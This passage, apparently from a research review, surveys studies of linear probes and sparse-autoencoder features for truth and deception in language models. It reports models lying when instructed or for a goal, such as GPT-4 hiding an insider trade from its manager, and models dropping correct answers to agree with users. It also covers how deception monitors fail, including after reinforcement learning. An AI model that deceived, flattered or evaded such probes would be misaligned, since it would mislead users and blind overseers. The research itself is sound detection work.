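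*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a partial solution. Its method sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's own average, whereas ordinary CCS subtracts one average from all prompts that end in the same word. If one cluster contains the prompts in which Alice says "positive" and another those in which she says "negative", her opinion has the same effect throughout each cluster, so the subtraction removes it. In Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS on the film reviews from 0.56 to 0.77. In other models, Alice's opinion often interfered with the probes too, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

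The method works only for opinions prominent enough to form clusters, and researchers still can't tell from the loss which of the remaining properties is truth. Burns had suggested there would be few such properties, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

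Training a probe on labels is a more direct solution. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer when CCS failed to find it.

### Separate signals for an observer and a character

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether a model represents a character's belief separately from the truth of a story. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces it with almond milk. In one version Noor sees this happen and in the other she doesn't. After each story came a statement about the pitcher, with one label for an all-knowing observer and another for Noor:

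| Noor sees the swap | Statement | Observer | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | The milk pitcher contains almond milk. | true | true |
| yes | The milk pitcher contains oat milk. | false | false |
| no | The milk pitcher contains almond milk. | true | false |
| no | The milk pitcher contains oat milk. | false | true |

Linear probes trained on the outputs of individual attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct, at the last token of the statement, accurately predicted the observer's label for many heads, especially in the middle layers. Probes on most heads did no better than chance on the character's label, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on held-out data.

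The result for the character is more informative than the result for the observer. Noor's label depends on both the kind of milk and whether she saw the swap, so the heads that predict it must already combine the two signals, as with negation. The observer's label is easier to predict because the coworker swaps the milk in both versions, so a probe could get it right just by detecting whether the statement describes the pitcher after the swap.

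Zhu and colleagues interpret the observer's label as the model's own belief. But the prompt contains everything relevant to these stories, so the model's belief can differ from the facts of a story only if the model misreads the story. The experiment therefore separates a character's belief from the facts of the story, but it does not separate the model's belief from those facts.

They also tested whether these signals affect the model's answers. They asked Mistral what each character believed, gave it two options, and added vectors to the outputs of selected heads while it answered. The last column shows how often the model answered correctly for both versions of a story.

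| Vector added | Character saw the change | Character didn't see it | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| away from "true for the observer" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| towards "true for the character, false for the observer" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Without intervention, Mistral usually chose the observer's answer even when the character couldn't have known it. Intervening along the direction that separated the two beliefs corrected many of these errors. The direction fitted on this task also helped on two related tasks. The share of stories for which Mistral answered both versions correctly rose from 26% to 33% when it had to predict the character's next action, and from 16% to 22% when it had to infer a belief from an action.

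The effect was less convincing in a second model, DeepSeek-7B. The same kind of intervention raised accuracy from 47% to 74% when the character hadn't seen the change but lowered it from 73% to 63% when the character had. The share with both answers correct rose only from 37% to 38%. In this model, the intervention may mostly have made the answer about the original situation more likely, regardless of what the character saw.

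### Truth scores in prompted and trained personas

A model can also play a character instead of reading about one. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play historical characters barely changed truth-probe scores, and they compared prompting with several stronger methods. They gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the character's voice, or trained it on 300 answers in that voice. They also used Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer the character's responses to its usual ones and then trains it on self-descriptions written in character.

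They used emergent misalignment as a comparison that involved no historical character. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. They rescaled the probe scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. The first two rows of the table cover falsehoods that the character would have accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a claim as if the model had said it, then told the model that many experts disagreed, to measure how firmly the models held to false claims. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

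| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because its probe score is for falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people behind them, while the behavioural tests used 13 categories of statement. The first two rows show that two models can both speak as Darwin but differ greatly in how far they stand by his mistakes. The model trained on in-character answers identified itself as the character 98% of the time, so its low scores weren't due to a failure to adopt the role.

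Lighter methods had a small effect too. For all 15 characters, prompting slightly raised the scores of falsehoods the character would have accepted relative to similar ones the character would have rejected. The accepted falsehoods still scored much closer to other falsehoods than to truths, so the probe doesn't mainly follow the character's belief when a prompt assigns the role. The result doesn't show whether the probe follows the model's belief or the facts, since Llama has presumably learned that the aether doesn't exist.

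Sturgeon and colleagues scored each statement in the user's turn, so one could object that the character had not asserted it. They report that scoring it in the model's own turn made little difference. In contrast, the long conversations used by Lampinen and colleagues did reverse truth scores.

The effects of training are harder to interpret because training can rotate the truth direction as well as change what the model believes. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe to each trained model. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.40 after Open Character Training and 0.58 after emergent misalignment. With the new probes, Open Character Training raised the scores of falsehoods the character would have accepted and lowered those of modern truths the character would have rejected. The rise also appeared with the original probe, but the fall did not, so there is weaker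 evidence that the model came to represent modern truths as less true. The model did deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often.

The probe scores were also somewhat related to the model's behaviour. For personas trained on in-character answers, the model defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so a score is a poor predictor of whether the model will defend a particular statement.

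### When a user pushes back

In ordinary conversation, false claims often come from the user. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models short trivia questions and trained a linear probe to predict whether the first answer was correct. Tran then froze the probe and applied it to the model's next answer, after the user repeated the question, agreed with the first answer, or named a correct or incorrect alternative. The probe measures whether the model's answer is correct, not whether a given statement is true.

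Qwen2.5-7B's revisions depended most on whether the user named an answer. On 200 questions, it corrected 65 wrong answers when the user objected and named the right one, but none when the user only repeated the question. It also changed 77 right answers to wrong ones when the user named a wrong answer without any criticism.

Tran concludes that the probe's score is associated with how persistently the model keeps an answer, rather than with truth. When Qwen kept a wrong answer after the user repeated the question, the score rose by an average of 0.38, although a probe that followed the facts should give a higher score only when the answer improves. The score rose by 0.64 when Qwen adopted the correct answer and fell by 0.35 when the user talked it out of a correct answer.

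That goes a little too far, since the score still distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Tran compared it with three other measures of confidence on 195 questions, before and after the user objected and named a wrong answer. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked to judge its own answer. The figures are AUROCs for correctness:

| Measure | First answer | After the user's objection |
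|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Likelihood of the answer's tokens | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Frozen probe, on held-out questions | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

P(True) fell by an average of 0.85 on answers that changed from right to wrong, so Qwen often gave the user's answer and then judged it to be false. By that measure, the model had complied without being persuaded, and the probe had become a worse guide to the model's assessment than asking the model directly.

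An equal increase in every second answer's score could explain why wrong answers scored higher, but not why the AUROC fell, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. The probe may be less reliable on second answers because it was trained only on first answers. Wrong answers' scores rose by 0.32 on held-out questions in Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, but the rise didn't hold up in four other models. These measurements are exploratory, and neither of Tran's two preregistered hypotheses met its criterion.

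The speaker can also be another model. In *Language Models Encode the Contextual Truth of Propositions*, Tran, Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger (2026) studied two language models working together on a task and found that one partner's assertion can shift the other's linear representation of whether a proposition is true. The second model may have accepted the claim, or it may have represented what its partner believed. Repeating the test with a partner the model had reason to distrust would help separate these explanations. If that partner's assertions shifted the representation just as much, the signal would probably be tracking the partner's belief.

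### Labels from the world and labels from the model

Supervised truth probes usually learn from labels that record what is true in the world. When the model is mistaken about a statement, the label is the opposite of the model's belief. Suppose a model is mistaken about 50 of 1,000 statements. A perfect detector of its beliefs would agree with 95% of the labels. So would a detector of facts that failed on 50 random statements. Using only facts the model is likely to know, as Marks and Tegmark did, gives cleaner labels but removes the cases that could show whether a probe detects beliefs or facts.

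Better fact-checking can't solve this problem, because the missing information is about the model. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. One approach would be to use the model's own consistent answers as labels:

1. Ask about each fact in many wordings, including negated ones, in separate conversations, and keep the facts on which the answers agree.
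2. Train a probe on facts for which the consistent answer is correct, so that both kinds of label are the same.
3. Test it on facts for which the consistent answer is wrong, so that the two kinds of label are opposite.

Measured against the model's labels on the test facts, a probe that follows the model's belief would have an AUROC near 1, and one that follows the facts would have an AUROC near 0. The test should ideally use errors peculiar to one model and should avoid common misconceptions, since a detector of popular belief would also score near 1 on those.

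Tran's persistent errors come closest to such a test set, but they also show why consistency isn't enough. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that it kept when the user repeated the question, and it corrected none of them when asked again in a new chat. This is weak evidence of belief, because the model was set to always choose the most likely token, so the same question was almost certain to produce the same answer. When Tran allowed the model to abstain if it wasn't confident, it abstained on 94% of these questions, compared with 62% of those it had answered correctly both times. Many of the errors were probably stable guesses, and excluding the abstentions would leave only about five of the 81.

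Even firm and consistent answers might not reflect what a model believes. A model trained to deny something would deny it however the question was worded, whether or not it represented the denial as true. A probe could then match labels based on the model's answers just by predicting what the model will say. To rule that out, researchers need cases in which the model asserts something it represents as false.

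## What happens inside a model that asserts what it represents as false

A model can output a false answer because it has the fact wrong, because someone told it to lie, because a lie helps it reach a goal, or because the user prefers that answer. The text may be the same in all four cases, but the activations should differ:

| Cause of the false answer | Expected truth signal | What else the activations should contain |
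|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | weak, or on the side of the wrong answer | nothing related to lying |
| Instruction to lie | on the side of the right answer, at least until the model prepares its reply | a trace of the instruction |
| Lie told for a goal | the same as for an instructed lie | a trace of the goal, but no instruction to lie |
| Agreement with the user | on the side of the right answer if the model abandons it late, absent if the user's opinion diverts retrieval | a trace of the user's opinion |

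A probe that disagrees with the model's answer is therefore only a starting point, because an honest mistake can produce the same disagreement.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

When asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a model may give "yes" a high probability while a probe on its activations favours "no". In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two now very old models. They call a disagreement confabulation when the model is confident of a wrong answer and the probe is unsure, and deception when the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. They use heterogeneity for cases where the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others. They took the word "deception" from earlier work and did not mean that the models intended to deceive anyone.

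The table gives accuracies for GPT-J. The last column shows a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities.

| Dataset | Model's answers | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (claims about well-known things) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the probes and the model rarely contradicted each other with high confidence on both sides. The probes did better than the model largely because they were better calibrated, meaning that answers they gave with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the probe gives "no" 0.55. If "no" is right, the probe is counted as correct and the model as wrong, but this doesn't show that the model knew the answer and hid it.

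Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. The model's answers to CREAK were no better than guesses, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the result. The probes also had an unfair advantage, since they were trained on thousands of labelled examples and the models answered without any. After GPT2-XL was trained on the same kind of examples, its answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK.

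### Facts a model can rank but not state

A stricter test asks whether the activations favour the right answer over every plausible wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a way of scoring answers:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores above the incorrect one) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

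A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, including P(True), the model's own judgment of each answer:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
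|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The probe had the highest K for every model and question type. Its average relative advantage over the best output-based score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. P(True) was always the best output-based score, so a model can confirm, when asked, some answers that it fails to generate.

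In 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Random scores would rank a right answer above ten different wrong ones about 9% of the time, so this result is impressive only for questions that drew many different wrong answers. The larger average K doesn't have this problem.

Hidden knowledge falls short of lying. K depends only on the order of the scores, and in the Volvo example the probe gave even the best answer less than 0.5. The researchers also had to supply the right answer before the activations could favour it. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person recognises the word but can't recall it. A model in that state makes an honest mistake, because it has no correct answer ready to withhold.

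### How an instruction to lie reverses the readout

Researchers can remove this doubt by telling a model to lie about facts that it states correctly when asked to be honest. In an early experiment, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, selected easy statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether each was true. With honest prompts, its accuracy reached 95% or more. Getting it to lie took some effort because it tended to say "False" whatever the statement. When they told it to lie and began its reply with words such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", its accuracy often fell below 5%, whereas a model that didn't know the facts would have scored about 50%.

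Researchers trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads just before the answer. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained with the honest prompt also worked with the lying prompt, with up to 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell to as low as 10%, and the honest and lying directions were nearly opposite.

Campbell and colleagues copied attention outputs from the honest run into the lying run. Doing this in layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying the outputs of only 46 heads in those layers, 0.9% of the model's heads, gave 83% accuracy on scientific facts but only 40% on statements about inventions. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first works out whether the statement is true and then negates the result.

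But the reversed direction need not mean that the model has negated its representation of the truth. The probes read the position from which the model is about to answer, where the activation should also contain the planned answer. Suppose truth moves an activation along *u* and the planned answer moves it along *v*, with the two directions perpendicular. With an honest prompt, the answer matches the truth, so true and false statements separate along *u* + *v*. With a lying prompt, they separate along *u* − *v*. The cosine between these directions is

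(|*u*|² − |*v*|²) / (|*u*|² + |*v*|²)

It starts at 1 when there is no planned answer yet, falls to 0 when *u* and *v* are equally long, and reaches −0.8 when *v* is three times as long as *u*. By then the measured direction has almost reversed, although the truth signal *u* hasn't changed.

Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals supports this explanation. In every version where a probe trained only on honest replies to allies was reversed on replies to rivals in later layers, the same kind of probe read the truth perfectly in earlier layers. The earlier probe may, however, only have read a copy of the value stated in the prompt.

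In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) followed the rotation through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 156 different instructions to lie. The honest and lying directions were nearly parallel until about layer 9, then became perpendicular and finally almost opposite. The same happened when the prompt told the model to agree with a user who was wrong. Such instructed agreement resembles instructed lying more than ordinary sycophancy, where Chen and colleagues found that the user's opinion can divert the model before it retrieves the right answer.

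The comparison set was questions that the model got wrong in at least eight of ten attempts without being instructed to lie. True and false statements separated less clearly on these questions, and no stable direction appeared that could rotate, as one would expect of honest mistakes.

Rotation also occurs in tasks that don't involve lying. Yang and colleagues asked the model whether an object was to the left or right of a person in a scene, which sometimes required taking another person's point of view. The left-right direction rotated in much the same way. A monitor that looked only for rotation would therefore also flag a model that was describing a scene from someone else's point of view. Yang and colleagues then copied activations from the lying run into the honest one and found that a few attention heads in the middle layers produced both the false answers and the rotation. They conclude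 that the two have a common cause, which doesn't show that the rotation causes the lie.

All these studies also fit a new direction for each prompt, which can make a change look larger than it is. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction about lying to rivals. Probes refitted to conversations with allies under each version had AUROCs for truth between 0.080 and 1.000 in conversations with rivals. A single probe, fitted under another version and then frozen, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. With one instruction, both probes classified conversations with allies perfectly, but on the same conversations with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The truth was therefore still readable in those conversations along the earlier direction.

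### Probes for the answer and traces of the instruction

Depending on how its training data is labeled, a probe can also learn to detect the model's answer rather than the statement's truth. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to be honest, gave them a neutral prompt, or told them to be dishonest and assess each statement incorrectly. They trained probes to predict the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for. The probes were accurate with all three prompts, and their accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

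Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains under the dishonest prompt and that later layers only change which word the model outputs. That may be right, but the probes can't show it, because the label under the dishonest prompt is always the opposite of the truth. A probe could succeed by decoding the truth and reversing it, or by decoding the planned answer. Training one probe on all three prompts with truth as the label would be a better test.

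They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned features, and averaged the features over all the statements in a dataset. The averages for honest and neutral prompts were similar, while those for the dishonest prompt differed sharply from both, mainly in layers 10 to 16 of the Llama model. If a dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, effects that depend only on whether a statement is true cancel out in the average. The remaining difference is mostly an effect of the prompt, and it could appear even if the model did not follow the instruction.

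Models often ignore instructions to lie. With the dishonest prompt, Mistral-7B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements was still 92%, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 97% to 10%. On statements with "or", the Llama model scored about 53% with every prompt, so it may not have known which of them were true.

Yang and colleagues compared honest answers, successful lies, and failed lies, in which the model told the truth despite an instruction to lie. Failed lies help distinguish the effect of the instruction from that of the answer. Along the direction from honest answers to successful lies, failed lies grouped with successful lies even though the model's answer was true, so that direction reflects the instruction. The researchers also fitted a direction that separates successful lies from failed ones. Honest answers grouped with failed lies along this direction, so it reflects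 whether the model actually lies.

A simple classifier that used these two directions and a truth direction at every layer told the three cases apart with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy was 77% on instructions with new wording.

### Lies told for a goal

It is easy to make a model lie by instructing it to, but a model that lies without being told to is a greater worry. *Truth is Universal* describes a test by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader. GPT-4 made a profitable trade on an insider tip and, without any instruction to lie, told its manager that the decision came from market analysis.

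A probe that flags such a reply may have detected any of three things. It may respond to the falsity of the sentence, to an intent to deceive, or to an instruction to lie. These cases would separate them:

| Case | False sentence | Intent to deceive | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lies because the prompt tells it to | yes | debatable | yes |
| The prompt tells it to lie, but it answers truthfully | no | debatable | yes |
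| It lies to close a sale | yes | yes | no |
| It translates a false sentence for a user | yes | no | no |
| It misleads a buyer with a true statement | no | yes | no |

The lie detector in *Truth is Universal* most likely responds to falsity rather than to an intent to deceive, since its training data were plain statements about cities, animals and similar topics, with no instructions and no one to deceive. Bürger and colleagues tested it on 26 role-playing scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct plays an estate agent, and a buyer asks about bugs in a house that has either hidden termites or no infestation. Across all the scenarios, the model wrote 208 replies, of which 49 were clearly lies and 55 clearly truthful. The TTPD classifier separated these lies from the truthful replies with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the mass-mean probe, 79%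 for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

These are good results for probes trained on such simple sentences, but only half of the replies counted. With 104 replies, the standard error for TTPD is about 2.4 percentage points, on top of the variation between training runs. The prompt mentions the termites, so "there are no bugs" contradicts it, and the probe could detect this contradiction without any representation of a motive. A useful control would be a scenario in which the narrator knows about the termites but the agent doesn't, so that the agent's denial is just as false but is an honest mistake.

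In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes more directly on deception. According to Jayabahu, their training data contrasted honest with deceptive instructions, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception not in the training data. Scenarios in this line of research include concealed insider trading, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and lies in role-play.

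A small difference in AUROC can mean a large difference in how many lies a detector catches. If the scores of lies and honest replies are normally distributed with the same spread, a cut-off that flags 1% of honest replies catches 56% of lies at an AUROC of 0.96 and 98% at 0.999. The results also depend on which honest replies are used to set the cut-off, since ordinary conversation may be easier to distinguish from lies than honest replies are in situations that encourage lying. If only one reply in 1,000 is a lie, about nine in ten alarms would be false even at an AUROC of 0.999.

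Training on contrasting instructions makes it hard to say what such a probe detects. Let *d*_h be how often the model lies under the honest instruction and *d*_d how often it lies under the deceptive one. If both are equally common, a perfect detector of the instruction agrees with a perfect detector of lies in a share of cases equal to

½ [(1 − *d*_h) + *d*_d]

For a model that lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 85% under the deceptive one, this is 0.90. Jayabahu built probes of this kind for his own game and tested them on replies given under the deceptive instruction, where the model sometimes told the truth anyway. Only two of his five tests had enough lies and enough truthful answers, and in those the AUROCs for distinguishing the two were 0.607 and 0.080. His probes could also identify the instruction from replies that made no claim about the secret value, and so could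 not be lies about it.

This doesn't show that Goldowsky-Dill's probes have the same fault. Success in scenarios without an explicit order to lie suggests that a probe has learned something broader than the wording of an instruction. It could be detecting an intent to deceive or a situation in which deception would be advantageous. Separating the two requires comparing lies and honest replies to the same prompts.

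Yang and colleagues came close to such a comparison by giving models roles, such as a salesperson on commission, without telling them to deceive anyone. Some replies were deceptive and others were truthful despite the incentive. A classifier trained on this setting distinguished the two from each other, and from replies to a prompt that asked for honesty, with 82% accuracy. The classifier trained on instructed lies reached 68%. Lying on command therefore has something in common with lying for a goal, but not enough for one to substitute for the other.

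### Wider tests of deception probes

Later tests have been less encouraging than the AUROCs of 0.96 and above. Ying and colleagues found that probes for plain truth worked in some goal-directed scenarios but not in others. Both their own probes and those from earlier studies failed on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. The system prompt used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, more than the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens. The best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, because it depends on picking the probes after seeing the results. On synthetic data, though, probes matched to a known kind of deception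 often beat the baseline without being picked this way.

How well probes detect deception in longer texts may also depend on the size of the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments written by models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason step by step. They also counted between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception by repeatedly removing one direction and fitting another, as Ying and colleagues did. These counts probably overstate the number of separate signals, since one feature can produce several such directions.

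The hardest case is a model that learned to lie because training rewarded it. Jayabahu cites an experiment by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which the AUROC of deception probes on unfamiliar data fell to an average of 0.376 after reinforcement learning, even though the training never penalised the model for being detected by the probe. A result below 0.5 could mean that the model learned to hide what it knows, or that the probe follows the prescribed answer, as in Jayabahu's game. Retraining the probe on labelled lies worked in that game, but it isn't possible for someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

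## Breaking activations into features for truth, falsehood and known facts

A supervised probe can only find a property that someone has already labelled. Sparse autoencoders, which Long and colleagues used to compare honest and dishonest prompts, learn large dictionaries of features from a model's activations without labels. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for. This method might reveal a feature for falsehood, if the model has one.

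### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each entry of an activation usually responds to many unrelated concepts, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders. But a sentence involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent. A sparse autoencoder therefore has many more features than an activation has entries, and its training favours using only a few features at a time.

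For an activation *x*, the encoder computes a list of feature strengths *a*, and the decoder turns this list back into an approximate activation *x̂*:

*a* = JumpReLU(*x* *W*_enc + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *a* *W*_dec + *b*_dec

JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so most entries of *a*, the sparse code, are zero. Each row of *W*_dec is the direction *d* of one feature, and *x̂* is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength, plus a constant. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), activations with 2,560 entries became codes with 16,384 entries, of which an average of 10.9 were active per prompt.

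Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the average of

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Other versions penalise the sum of the feature strengths, or keep only the *K* strongest features.

If three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no constant terms and λ = 0.1, the activation (1.8, 2.4) can be reconstructed exactly in two ways. Using the first two features, at strengths 1.8 and 2.4, gives a loss of 0.2, while using the third alone, at strength 3, gives a loss of 0.1. If the activation shifts slightly to (2.0, 2.4), an exact reconstruction needs two features and still has a loss of 0.2. The third feature alone, at strength 3.12, leaves a squared error of 0.026 but has a loss of 0.126, so the best code leaves out most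 of the small change. A weak truth signal, such as the one Poulis and colleagues found for arithmetic, could disappear in the same way.

Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or by asking another language model to describe what those texts have in common. Both the name and the feature itself may be wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses artificial activations with known features to show that an autoencoder learns incorrect features if its number of active features is set incorrectly. This error is hard to notice in a real language model because nobody knows the model's true features.

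### Features for known and unknown names

The clearest result related to truth is about whether a model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

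They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score for detecting unknown names was

*s* = *f*_unknown − *f*_known

where each *f* is the share of those names on which the feature was active. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, but on 40% of unknown songs and 30% of known ones. Its scores are 0.85 for players and 0.10 for songs. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, so this one would rank poorly. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

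The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the top feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the top feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues next added these features' directions to the activations of the chat version of the model. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but it made up an answer when they raised the known-name feature. Raising the unknown-name feature made the model decline a question about a famous player. On questions about unknown names, raising the unknown-name feature brought the refusal rate close to 100% for every type of name, while raising the known-name feature reduced it only slightly.

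The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations themselves, so the steered model was far from its normal state. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by changing the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features seem to act partly through attention. Some later attention heads, which copy facts from the position of a name to the end of the prompt, attend less to unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature on a known name reduced this attention, while raising the known-name feature increased it. A model steered towards "unknown" may therefore decline to answer partly because it retrieves fewer facts about the name.

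Anthropic later traced a related circuit in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a similar dictionary. "Can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responds with an apology when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Raising the known-name features made it give Batkin a seemingly random sport. Unexpectedly, raising the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

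### Why a familiar name does not make a statement true

Recognising a name and judging a statement about it are separate tasks, and all four combinations occur:

| Statement | Name | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | known | true |
| The city of Paris is in Spain. | known | false |
| The city of Anthon is in the United States. | unknown | true |
| The city of Anthon is in Spain. | unknown | false |

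Gemma's unknown-name feature is active on "Anthon", the name of a small city in Iowa. Ferrando and colleagues measured the features at the last token of the name, before the model has processed the country in the sentence, so the feature can't represent the sentence's truth there.

A familiar name doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper he did not write. Some known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. The model had apparently recognised his name without being able to identify his papers.

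A probe for answer correctness could also rely on familiarity as one sign of difficulty. Familiarity might help explain how Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probes recognised statements about invented places as neither true nor false.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors when a model does answer. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they compared how active features were before correct and incorrect answers. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation or that a patient's condition had not been disclosed, so it seems to represent missing information rather than falsehood.

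### Candidate features for truth and deception

Truth may not correspond to a single feature even if a probe finds a clear truth direction. Feature strengths are never negative, so one feature can't represent "true" when positive and "false" when negative. An autoencoder could learn separate features for truth and falsehood, or only a falsehood feature that is inactive on true statements. It could also spread truth over many features that each cover one topic or kind of sentence.

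Researchers have reported many features whose names suggest a link to truth or falsehood. They base these names on the texts that activate the features, so a feature named for lying might be active on news reports about lying politicians but inactive on "Paris is in Spain", which is false but doesn't mention lying. In 2024, Anthropic found features related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

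*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested some of these features in Gemma. The researchers searched Gemma Scope for features whose names contained words such as "deception" and "falsehood", then changed the features' strengths while the model played a game that rewarded lying. Only three changes affected deception, and the features' names were a poor guide to their effects. Suppressing three features together as far as possible sometimes prevented lies, but left the text barely coherent. Raising a feature for people being tricked could make the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest. The third change was to raise a feature whose name described articles and linking words in formal declarations, which produced guilty admissions that resembled public apologies.

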